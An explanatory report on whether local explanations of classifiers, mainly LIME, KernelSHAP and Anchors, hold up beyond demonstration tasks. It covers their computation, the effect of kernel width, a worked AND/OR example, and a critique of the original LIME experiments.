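# Do Local Explanations of Classifiers Hold Up Beyond Their Demonstration Tasks?

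## What local explanations of a classifier are and what they are meant to do

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applicants into likely or unlikely to repay. Most classifiers now in use learned their sorting rule from large numbers of labelled examples, and often nobody can read the resulting rule. A local explanation is an account of why a classifier gave the output it did for one input.

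A bank deciding on a loan might give a model the applicant's income, debts, payment record and length of credit history. The model returns a probability of default, and the bank refuses everyone above some threshold. In the United States, the bank must then give the refused applicant a notice of the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that, under the official interpretation of the rule, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The federal regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty still stands.

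With a scorecard that adds up points, a clerk can find the reasons for a decision by checking where the applicant lost the most points. A neural network has no such list of points to check. It is a black box, a term that Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies both to models too complicated for any human to understand and to models whose owners keep the workings secret.

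A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction produced after the model is trained, without changing the model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, contrasts it with transparency, which means understanding the model's mechanism. Lipton points out that people's own explanations may well be post hoc too, since how a person makes a decision could be quite separate from how they explain it. With a post-hoc explanation, the bank can keep its accurate model and still have something to put in the letter. The drawback is that the explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin argues that such an imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would be identical to the original and could replace it. Rudin's remedy is to use only readable models for high-stakes decisions. Whether the bank needs a black box at all is a fair question,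 but it is separate from whether explanations of black boxes work.

Explanations can also be global or local. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. It might show that debt matters more than income across the bank's applicants. A local explanation covers one case, and might show that two missed payments decided the outcome for a particular applicant. The two can differ a good deal. Missed payments may matter little overall, because few applicants have any, but still decide the outcome for someone who does. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made this point in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input. The result is a feature attribution, a short list of the input's parts with a number for how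 much each contributed to the prediction. Scientists still routinely use LIME and related methods, according to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026).

### The uses claimed in 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME because people will not use a model they do not trust and should not use one that is untrustworthy. They claimed four uses for LIME.

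One use was deciding whether to act on a single prediction. In their example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can then judge whether these are reasonable grounds for the diagnosis. Another use was deciding whether to trust a model as a whole before deploying it. They proposed helping users decide this by showing them a few explained predictions, chosen to cover as much of the model's behaviour as possible.

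Explanations were also meant to help people choose between models. Accuracy on held-out data (examples not used in training) can favour the wrong model, and it does not measure some goals. A website might prefer a slightly less accurate recommender that does not rely on features typical of clickbait, if clickbait drives readers away in the long run. Finally, explanations were meant to help people fix a model by finding features it should not use, removing them and retraining it.

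All four depend on the user's own knowledge. The doctor compares the list with what they already know about flu. This works only if the list is right about the classifier and the doctor is right about what a good classifier would use.

### Spurious cues

The comparison works best against spurious cues, which are input features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. A classifier that exploits the number will score well on both the training data and held-out data, which contain the same correlation, and then do badly on new patients. Accuracy on that dataset cannot reveal the problem, but a list of features with "patient ID" at the top can. Their own text example was a collection of newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. The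 word "Posting", part of the message header, occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Some cues are easier for an attribution to highlight than others. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) uses planted cues, which experimenters add so that they know the right explanation in advance. The cues were a coloured square in the corner of each picture, a background associated with the class, and a colour cast over the whole image. Each has a counterpart in real data: markers and borders in photographs of skin lesions, objects usually photographed in the same surroundings, and images whose tint depends on the site where they were taken. The tighter the link between cue and label, the better the classifier did on test pictures with the same link and the worse it did once the cue was random. An attribution can highlight the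 square, but it has no single part of the picture to highlight when the cue is a colour cast.

Some patterns mislead even though they are not strictly spurious. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did have a lower risk in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. An explanation could show that the model used asthma in its predictions, but only a reader who knew how hospitals treat patients with asthma would see the problem.

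### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

An explanation can be good in three ways, and it can have any one of these qualities without the other two. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the classifier relies on. Plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person. Usefulness is how much it improves a person's performance on a stated task. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflate faithfulness and plausibility, which is easy to do because a reasonable-looking explanation feels correct.

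An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but doesn't reflect how the model decides. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant because of their postcode, but the notice cites high debt relative to income. The reason sounds sensible, so everyone accepts it. The applicant pays off the debt, applies again and is refused again. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones. More recently, Dembinsky and colleagues trained image classifiers to produce attributions that fell on the object in the picture. On average, this improved the match with the object by up to 14 percentage points, but accuracy with the cue randomised rose by at most 1.6 points.

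*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an explanation that is faithful to the model but can still mislead its user. A disease is related to blood pressure and unrelated to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model uses the patient's age to judge how unusual a reading is. An attribution that gives weight to age is then correct about the model, but a doctor who knows that age has no bearing on the disease may well see it as a flaw and reject a sound prediction. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In the simplest version of the problem, the measurement is x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the thing to predict and x₂ is noise unrelated to y. The best possible model computes x₁ + x₂, which equals y exactly, so it gives the noise the same weight as the measurement.

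This is a serious objection to the uses claimed in 2016, because LIME is one of the methods that give weight to suppressors, and those weights mislead the doctor who checks an explanation against prior knowledge. The objection probably matters most for correlated measurements, as in medicine, and less for a word like "Posting", which isn't obviously correcting for anything.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a thought experiment in which explanations are useful without being faithful. A system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Users would still make better decisions, because they would believe the explanations that looked sensible and doubt the odd ones. A user who noticed the pattern could keep benefiting from it without finding either kind of highlight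 reasonable. Better user performance therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

Trust in an explanation also depends on who is reading it. Han and Ektefaie (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, found that laypeople trusted an explanation more when it was more faithful, while domain experts trusted it more when it agreed with what they already believed. This is a difficulty for a method whose claimed uses depend on expert knowledge.

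A surrogate can give the same outputs as the classifier near the input in question, a property called local fidelity, without being faithful, because two models can agree on outputs while using different information. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a surrogate built on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, but it would wrongly suggest that the model uses race, which it never received as an input.

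Even with full knowledge of the model, a decision can have more than one correct explanation. Shanklin and colleagues describe a lender's model in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One standard method assigns 2 points to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by the full 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. The even split is a reasonable way to apportion responsibility for the score, but an applicant who wants to know what to fix needs to know how much each correction would lower it.

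### Three levels of evaluation

The usual framework for testing explanation methods comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguishes three levels of evaluation by the people and tasks involved.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses computation alone, with a formal measure, such as the number of features in the explanation, as a proxy for quality. It is inexpensive, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where studies with people have already validated the measure. Human-grounded evaluation has people, usually laypeople, do a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations or do forward simulation, which means predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.

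For the bank, the cheapest test would measure how closely the surrogate tracks the model's scores. In a human-grounded test, online volunteers would guess which applicants the model rates as too risky. At the top level, loan officers would decide on actual applications, with and without explanations, and the researchers would count bad loans and wrongful refusals.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". Few researchers test their methods with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 (0.7%) that had. That figure is surely too low, since the search caught only papers whose title or abstract mentioned human testing in certain set phrases. An earlier survey that they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences,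 put the share at one in five, but even so, most methods reach their users without having been tested on any of them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open how results at one level carry over to another, and the early evidence is discouraging. Buçinca and colleagues tested a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals and justified its answers with either similar meals or a list of ingredients. When the task was to predict the AI's answer, 62% of people preferred the version that showed similar meals, but 63% preferred the ingredient list when the task was to judge the food themselves with the AI's help. Yet people judging the food were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with the ingredient list. When the AI was wrong, 48% of their answers were right with the list, compared with 63% with similar meals.

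Testing explanations on a realistic task doesn't guarantee that the results will hold up either. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated a study of professional fraud analysts in which explanations had appeared to help. They used the true rate of fraud instead of an artificial half-and-half mix, measured money lost instead of plain accuracy, and found no benefit from the explanations.

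A result can fail to hold when the scoring changes within one company's fraud department, so it is reasonable to wonder whether results hold across larger differences between tasks. LIME owes much of its reputation to demonstration tasks, which researchers build or choose to show a method exposing a particular failure. In the most famous one, researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Haufe and colleagues warn that when developers pick the datasets and models used to demonstrate an algorithm, the abilities it shows may be coincidental. A bank or a hospital may have a model with no flaw, or with a flaw that nobody has thought of. What does success on a demonstration task tell us about tasks like theirs?

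## How LIME computes an explanation

Whether LIME's success in explaining a husky classifier carries over to loan decisions depends partly on what its numbers mean. LIME computes them entirely from the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, without using the classifier's internal workings.

Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses the example of a spam filter for YouTube comments. The filter, a deep decision tree, gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. LIME explains that output in six steps.

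1. Split the input into parts. The comment has seven, counting the smiley. They form the interpretable representation, which works like a row of seven switches that are all on for the original comment.
2. Switch parts off at random. One altered copy reads "Christmas Song visit my ;)" and another reads "For visit my channel! ;)".
3. Query the classifier on every copy. Without "channel!" the spam probability drops to 17%. Without "Christmas" and "Song" it stays at 99%.
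4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. Both of these copies have lost two parts out of seven, so they get the same weight, which is 0.71 in Molnar's version.
5. Select K parts for the explanation, where K is small enough for a person to read the result.
6. Fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs, using only the selected parts. The weights of this local surrogate are the explanation.

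Here "channel!" gets a large positive weight, and the other words in the explanation get zero.

A word's weight is meant to estimate how much the predicted probability would fall if the word were deleted. In *LIME*, a blog post from April 2016, the method's developers explain why a classifier assigned a newsgroup message to atheism with probability 0.57. The words "Host" and "NNTP", both from the message header, had weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both should therefore lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the developers report that it did.

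### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the probability the classifier returns for the class in question, and g is a model from G, a family of simple models. L measures how poorly g approximates f near x, πₓ is the weighting that defines "near", and Ω(g) is a penalty for g's complexity. The explanation ξ(x) is the g that minimizes the sum of L and Ω(g).

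G could contain decision trees or lists of rules, but Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models. With an intercept, which the software also fits, such a model is

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d

where d is the number of parts and z′ is a copy's row of switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Each w from w₁ onwards is the weight of one part. The intercept w₀ is the surrogate's output when everything is off.

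The loss adds up squared errors over all the altered copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this formula z is the copy as the classifier receives it, such as a shortened text, and z′ is the same copy written as switches. The gap between the classifier's output and the surrogate's is squared, then multiplied by the copy's weight. That weight comes from an exponential kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

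D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance zero has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards zero as the distance grows, faster when σ is smaller. The LIME software divides by 2σ² instead of σ², which only rescales the width. The widths below use the software's convention.

The penalty Ω is zero for a model with at most K non-zero weights and infinite for any other. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues use the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so pushes weak ones to exactly zero. They start with a Lasso penalty so high that every weight is zero, lower it until K parts have non-zero weights, and then refit those K by weighted least squares.

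The LIME library does this a little differently. According to its documentation, it adds parts one at a time when K is six or less. For a larger K, it fits all the parts and keeps those with the largest weights. Its final fit is a ridge regression, which shrinks the weights slightly. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) found that this shrinkage makes virtually no difference with the default 5,000 copies.

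### Text, tables and images

The software uses the same formulas for every kind of data and changes only how it switches a part off and how it measures distance.

For text, the parts are the distinct words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default procedure. For each copy, the software draws a number between 1 and d, all equally likely, and deletes that many words at random, removing every occurrence of each. Copies with nearly everything missing are therefore as common as copies with one word missing. The distance is 1 − √(1 − s/d), where s is the number of deleted words. It depends on how many words are gone and never on which ones, so deleting "not" counts as no bigger a change than deleting "the". At the default width of 0.25, a copy with half its words has a weight of 0.50, and a copy with a tenth of them has a weight of 0.02. (The documentation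 gives the width as 25 because the code multiplies the distance by 100.)

Tables need another approach because setting a loan applicant's income to zero doesn't switch it off, since zero is itself a meaningful income. By default, the software divides each numerical column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for each column and then a value within that bin. A column counts as switched on if its value falls in the same bin as the original. The explanation is therefore about ranges, for example that an income between 30,000 and 45,000 counted against the applicant.

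Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, as a result, two applicants who fall into the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise, however much they differ within those bins. But if an applicant's income crosses a bin boundary by even one dollar, the explanation can change completely.

The table version is also not very local. The distance depends on how many columns have changed bin, and the default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. At that width, a copy that differs from the applicant in every column still gets a weight of 0.41, and a typical copy, with three quarters of its columns changed, gets 0.51. With ten columns, only about one copy in a million shares all the applicant's bins, so the software will almost certainly not draw one at random in a run of 5,000 copies.

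When the kernel is very wide, a column's weight is the classifier's average output with that column in the applicant's bin, minus its average output with the column in any other bin, while every other column varies at random. This weight describes an average over the whole table more than it describes one applicant. The columns also vary independently, so many copies have combinations of values that no real applicant has.

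For images, the parts are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Altering a single pixel would barely change the output, because so many pixels contribute to it. The software switches a superpixel off by painting over it, usually in grey, and the explanation highlights the patches with the largest positive weights. The default is 1,000 copies instead of 5,000, presumably because querying an image classifier is slow. In 2016, explaining one prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes, while explaining one by a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

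The choice of parts limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no selection of superpixels can explain why.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

LIME does well on the simplest classifiers but runs into difficulty when two parts of the input interact. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that if a text classifier only checks for one word, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and all the others 0, given enough perturbed copies of the text. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for tabular data, LIME's weights for a linear model are proportional to the model's coefficients, and columns the model does not use get zero.

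Suppose a text has two words, A and B. The classifier AND returns 1 only if both words are present, and the classifier OR returns 1 if at least one is. Keeping or removing each word gives four possible copies of the text, which all count equally at first.

| Copy | AND returns | Surrogate for AND | OR returns | Surrogate for OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| A only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
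| B only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Empty | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

With equal weighting, the least-squares weight of A is the average output with A present minus the average with A absent. For AND that is (1 + 0)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5. For OR it is (1 + 1)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. By symmetry, B gets 0.5 in both cases. The two surrogates differ only in their intercepts, which are −0.25 for AND and 0.25 for OR.

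The two surrogates also fit equally well. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so each surrogate's squared errors add up to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The squared deviations of the outputs from their average add up to 0.75. Both surrogates therefore explain 1 − 0.25/0.75, or two thirds, of the variance.

So a user who sees "A: 0.5, B: 0.5" cannot tell whether the classifier computes AND or OR. Suppose A is a missed payment, B is a high level of debt, and an output of 1 means the loan is refused. An applicant with both problems can get the loan by fixing either one under AND, but must fix both under OR.

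Now suppose the fit uses only the original and the two copies with one word deleted. The surrogate has three numbers to fit (two weights and an intercept), so it can match the three outputs exactly. For AND, deleting either word takes the output from 1 to 0, so both weights are 1. For OR, deleting either word changes nothing, so both weights are 0.

The explanations now differ, but the one for OR is strange because it gives no weight to the only two words the classifier uses. It still correctly describes what happens when one word is removed. But an applicant with two reasons for refusal, each sufficient on its own, would see neither listed.

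### Kernel width

If each of the four copies appears once and the text kernel sets their weights, the answer moves gradually from one of these two extremes to the other as the kernel width shrinks.

| Kernel width | Weight of a copy missing one word | Weight of the empty copy | AND: weight of each word | OR: weight of each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
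| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A wide kernel gives the average effect of a word over many combinations of the other words, while a narrow kernel gives the effect of removing that word from the text as it stands. Both are fair descriptions of the classifier, but users can't tell from the list of weights which effect they are seeing.

The effect of a given width also depends on the input. In a two-word text, removing both A and B leaves nothing, so the copy is as far from the original as possible. In a long text, a copy without A and B can still be very close to the original. For texts with many words and a wide kernel, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give about 0.5 to each of the two words that AND needs, and about 0.3 to each word when a classifier needs three. Mardaoui and Garreau also prove that LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the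 sum of their explanations. OR equals A plus B minus AND, so each of its words gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the two classifiers are again indistinguishable. At the default width, the formulas give roughly 0.63 for AND and 0.37 for OR, but a user would need to know about this effect to interpret the difference.

The sign of a weight can depend on the width too. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. The default, 0.25, is close to the point where the sign flips. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. Molnar considers this the biggest problem with LIME and asks of the default for tables, "where does the 0.75 even come from?"

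A very narrow kernel doesn't solve the problem, because it gives few copies any real weight, and the result then depends heavily on which copies the software happened to draw. The number of copies that Mardaoui and Garreau need for their guarantee also grows steeply as the width shrinks.

Molnar advises trying several settings and checking whether the explanations make sense. There may be no better approach in practice, but it is risky when the purpose is to find a flaw. The explanation of a flawed classifier ought to look wrong, so someone who adjusts the kernel width until the explanation looks sensible could miss the flaw.

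### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed KernelSHAP, which avoids the need to choose a width. It fits the same kind of linear model and uses the same kind of on/off copies as LIME, but takes the weights of the copies from a result in game theory.

The result concerns Shapley values, which come from a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If the parts of the input are added one at a time, each part's credit is the change in output when it is added. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For AND, the word added second gets all the credit, and each word is second in half of the orders, so both get 0.5. For OR, the word added first gets all the credit, so both again get 0.5.

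Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only weights for such a linear model that meet three conditions. The weights and the intercept must add up to the classifier's output on the original input. A part that is missing from the original must get a weight of zero. If the classifier changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that part's weight must not fall. LIME can violate the first condition. In the first table above, the surrogate for AND returns 0.75 on the original text, while the classifier returns 1.

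They also found the kernel that makes the regression return Shapley values. For an input with M parts, a copy with k parts switched on has the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of M. With ten parts, a copy that has one part on gets a weight of 0.1, and so does a copy that has nine on. A copy with five on gets about 0.0014. The formula gives infinite weight to the full input and the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both. LIME's kernel treats nearly empty copies as distant and all but ignores them when the width is small, while KernelSHAP counts them as heavily as nearly complete ones.

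KernelSHAP thus removes an arbitrary setting, the width, but the ambiguity remains. AND and OR get identical explanations, and the user can't adjust the width to separate them. The user still has to choose what replaces a part that is switched off. For tables, the replacements are usually values from a set of background examples.

### Changing the representation

How the data are represented to the model can also change an explanation. Patel (2026) tested this in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, using a random forest that uses American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel kept the trained model fixed but rounded each person's age to the middle of a bin before the model received it, using three, five or ten bins of equal width or equal population. In each of these six conditions, Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the predictions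 for the same 120 people.

Both methods draw copies at random, so their explanations vary slightly between runs on the same data. Patel measured this noise by running each method repeatedly on the unrounded data. KernelSHAP's attribution to age changed by more than its noise in all six conditions, by 2.4 to 59 times as much. LIME's changed by more than its noise in only two conditions, both with three bins. The predictions barely changed, with a different predicted class for at most 5.8% of people.

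LIME is not necessarily the more robust method. Its noise was about five times KernelSHAP's once Patel put both on a common scale, so a real shift is harder to detect with LIME. Patel also suggests that fitting a straight line across several age steps may average them away. Some of KernelSHAP's movement is legitimate, because rounding the age changes the model's input.

The order of the features was much more stable than the size of their attributions. In every condition, the typical person's three most important features stayed the same. After such a change, a bank would probably list the same main reasons for a decision, but it might have to revise any figures it gives for how much each reason counted. The test covered only one feature, one dataset and one model, so the numbers won't transfer.

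Patel turned off LIME's own binning for the main comparison because it would have binned the ages in every condition, including the one meant to have no bins. Turning it back on raised the share of variance that the typical surrogate explained from 0.545 to 0.623. LIME's binning is on by default, so most users get it.

### Anchors

A linear model divides credit among the parts of an input, so under equal weighting it cannot distinguish AND from OR. LIME's developers, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, later proposed using rules instead. Their *Anchors* (2018) explains a prediction with a condition that almost always secures it, whatever the rest of the input contains. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair "not" and "bad", because the model almost always predicts a positive review when both words are present.

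Formally, a rule A that holds for the input x is an anchor if

E[ 1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0 ] ≥ τ

where the average runs over altered copies z that satisfy the rule, and f here returns a class, not a probability. The left side is the rule's precision, and the authors set the threshold τ to 0.95. Among the rules that pass, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, meaning the share of all altered copies to which it applies.

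The search begins with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest estimated precision, until the rule is precise enough. This basic form of the search doesn't measure coverage directly, but shorter rules tend to cover more inputs. For AND, the anchor is "A and B", because a rule with only A fails whenever B is missing. For OR, either word alone is an anchor.

Unlike a list of weights, a rule also shows which inputs it applies to. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in "not bad", and a reader could easily but wrongly assume the same for "not good". However, an anchor covers only the inputs that satisfy it, so if either "not" or "bad" is missing, the user learns nothing from it about what the model will do. Predictions close to the boundary between classes may also need long rules that apply to very few inputs.

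### Choosing which explanations to show

A person judging a whole classifier can read only a few explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 paper includes a procedure, submodular pick, for selecting them.

It starts by explaining a large number of inputs and arranging the results in a table W, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of input i, ignoring its sign. Each feature then gets an overall importance:

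Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The square root keeps common features from dominating completely, since a hundred times the total weight gives only ten times the importance. The coverage of a set V of explanations is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of them:

c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ Iⱼ, over every feature j with Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V

LIME aims to find the set of at most B explanations with the highest coverage, where B is the number the user is willing to read. If the set already contains a message explained by "Posting" and "Host", another message explained by the same two words adds no coverage, but one explained by "church" adds that word's full importance.

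Checking every possible set would take too long, so the procedure repeatedly adds whichever explanation raises coverage the most. This method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The guarantee holds because coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation adds less coverage as the set grows.

Submodular pick favours features that matter for many inputs, so it suits common flaws such as reliance on the "Posting" header. A flaw that affects one loan applicant in a thousand would have a low importance score and could easily be left out of the final selection. By default, the library explains a random sample of 1,000 inputs and shows five, so a rare case may not be in the sample. Ribeiro and colleagues also left the method unfinished for images, because a superpixel in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

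## The tests in the original LIME paper and what they can show

Ribeiro and colleagues ran six experiments on LIME in 2016, three entirely on a computer and three with people. The husky experiment is the best known, but it had the fewest participants of the three that involved people, and some of the other experiments are better evidence for the method.

### Simulated users

In the computer experiments, classifiers sorted 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews into positive and negative. For each review, LIME generated 15,000 altered copies and listed ten words. Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with three other ways of choosing the words. The Parzen method imitates the classifier over the whole dataset and picks the words to which the imitation is most sensitive. The greedy method keeps deleting the word that contributes most until the prediction changes or ten words are gone. The random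 method picks ten words by chance.

In one experiment, they checked whether the explanations listed the right words. They trained two kinds of classifier that a person can read, a logistic regression and a decision tree, to use at most ten words for any review. They could then look up which words a classifier had used and count how many the explanation included. LIME found over 90% of these words for both classifiers and both sets of reviews. The greedy method did much worse on the trees, where deleting a single word often changes nothing, as with OR in the example above.

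The test was easier than the limit of ten words suggests. Maas (2020), in *How do you explain that?*, reran the original code and found that the logistic regression used only two or three words per review on average, and the tree about 1.5, while LIME could select ten. When Maas changed the logistic regression to use seven to ten words on average, every method found a smaller share of them. Maas also scored whether the most important words came first, and on that measure LIME fell below 80% for the logistic regression while KernelSHAP stayed at 90% or above. Ribeiro and colleagues left out two other sets of reviews because the results were similar. On one of these, reviews of kitchen goods, Maas found that the Parzen method recovered more of the logistic regression's words than LIME did.

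A logistic regression is also very close to the kind of model that LIME fits, and people can interpret it without LIME. A method meant for black boxes should at least succeed on such a model.

The next experiment tested whether explanations help a user decide which single predictions to trust, and it did include black boxes. Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, to represent features like email headers. If deleting those words from a review changed the classifier's prediction, they counted the prediction as untrustworthy. A simulated user had to judge this from the explanation alone. With LIME or Parzen, the user discounted the untrustworthy words and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's prediction changed. The greedy and random methods give no weights, so the user distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word.

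The score was F1, which is high only if the user trusts most of the predictions that deserve trust and few that don't. Across four classifiers and both sets of reviews, F1 ranged from 91.8 to 96.7 out of 100 for LIME, from 81.7 to 94.3 for Parzen, and from 45.0 to 58.1 for greedy. It was about 14.5 for random.

The lowest scores are largely due to the scoring rule. Ten words picked at random include at least one untrustworthy word about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), so a user with random explanations distrusts nearly every prediction. Parzen is the fairer comparison, and LIME's lead over it ranged from about 2 points to about 13. The test also measures local fidelity more than trust, which suits LIME, because the score depends on how well the surrogate predicts the effects of deleting words and LIME fits its surrogate to those effects.

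Maas noticed that the scoring ignored cases where the surrogate and the classifier disagree about a review before any words are deleted. With a penalty for those cases, LIME scored between 80 and 84 on nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a review by its similarity to reviews with known labels. It still scored at least 93.9 on all the other classifiers.

The last simulation tested how well explanations help a user choose between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both, so it no longer predicted the class. They then trained pairs of random forests until the two models' validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% but their test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A simulated user looked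 at a few explanations from each model, marked any artificial features as untrustworthy, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, LIME did consistently better than the greedy method. It did best with submodular pick, especially when the user saw only a few explanations.

This setup is demanding in that the planted cues are weak and validation accuracy doesn't help to choose between the models. Each cue is only twice as common in one class as in the other, and both models can use them. But the simulated user recognises every artificial feature. A real user has to know that a feature doesn't belong in the explanation, and only the experiments with people test whether users can do this.

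### The newsgroup classifiers

Two of the experiments with people used the newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. The flaw in these messages came with the dataset, 20 Newsgroups, rather than being planted for the experiments. Several papers had used this dataset as a benchmark to compare models. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports that "posting" appeared in almost 20% of the test messages too, but in only two of those about Christianity. Using the word therefore raised a classifier's held-out accuracy.

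The LIME paper tests how such classifiers do elsewhere, using 819 web pages from each side. It compares two support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. One was trained on the original messages and the other on a cleaned version that left out many of the features that would not carry over to other texts.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
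| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned very little about religion. Anyone choosing between the classifiers by held-out accuracy would still have picked it.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each saw up to six messages, with explanations of up to six words from both classifiers side by side. Four groups of 100 each saw a different combination of LIME or greedy explanations with random or submodular pick. With LIME and submodular pick, 89% chose the cleaned classifier, according to *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions* by Singh, one of LIME's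 developers. Most workers said they chose as they did because one classifier clearly used more meaningful words.

The result matters because accuracy favored the other classifier. Still, all four groups did well, including those with greedy explanations, which had scored poorly in the simulated trust test, so the difference between the two classifiers was probably easy to see from almost any list of words. The test had no comparison group without explanations, and participants had to choose exactly one of the two classifiers.

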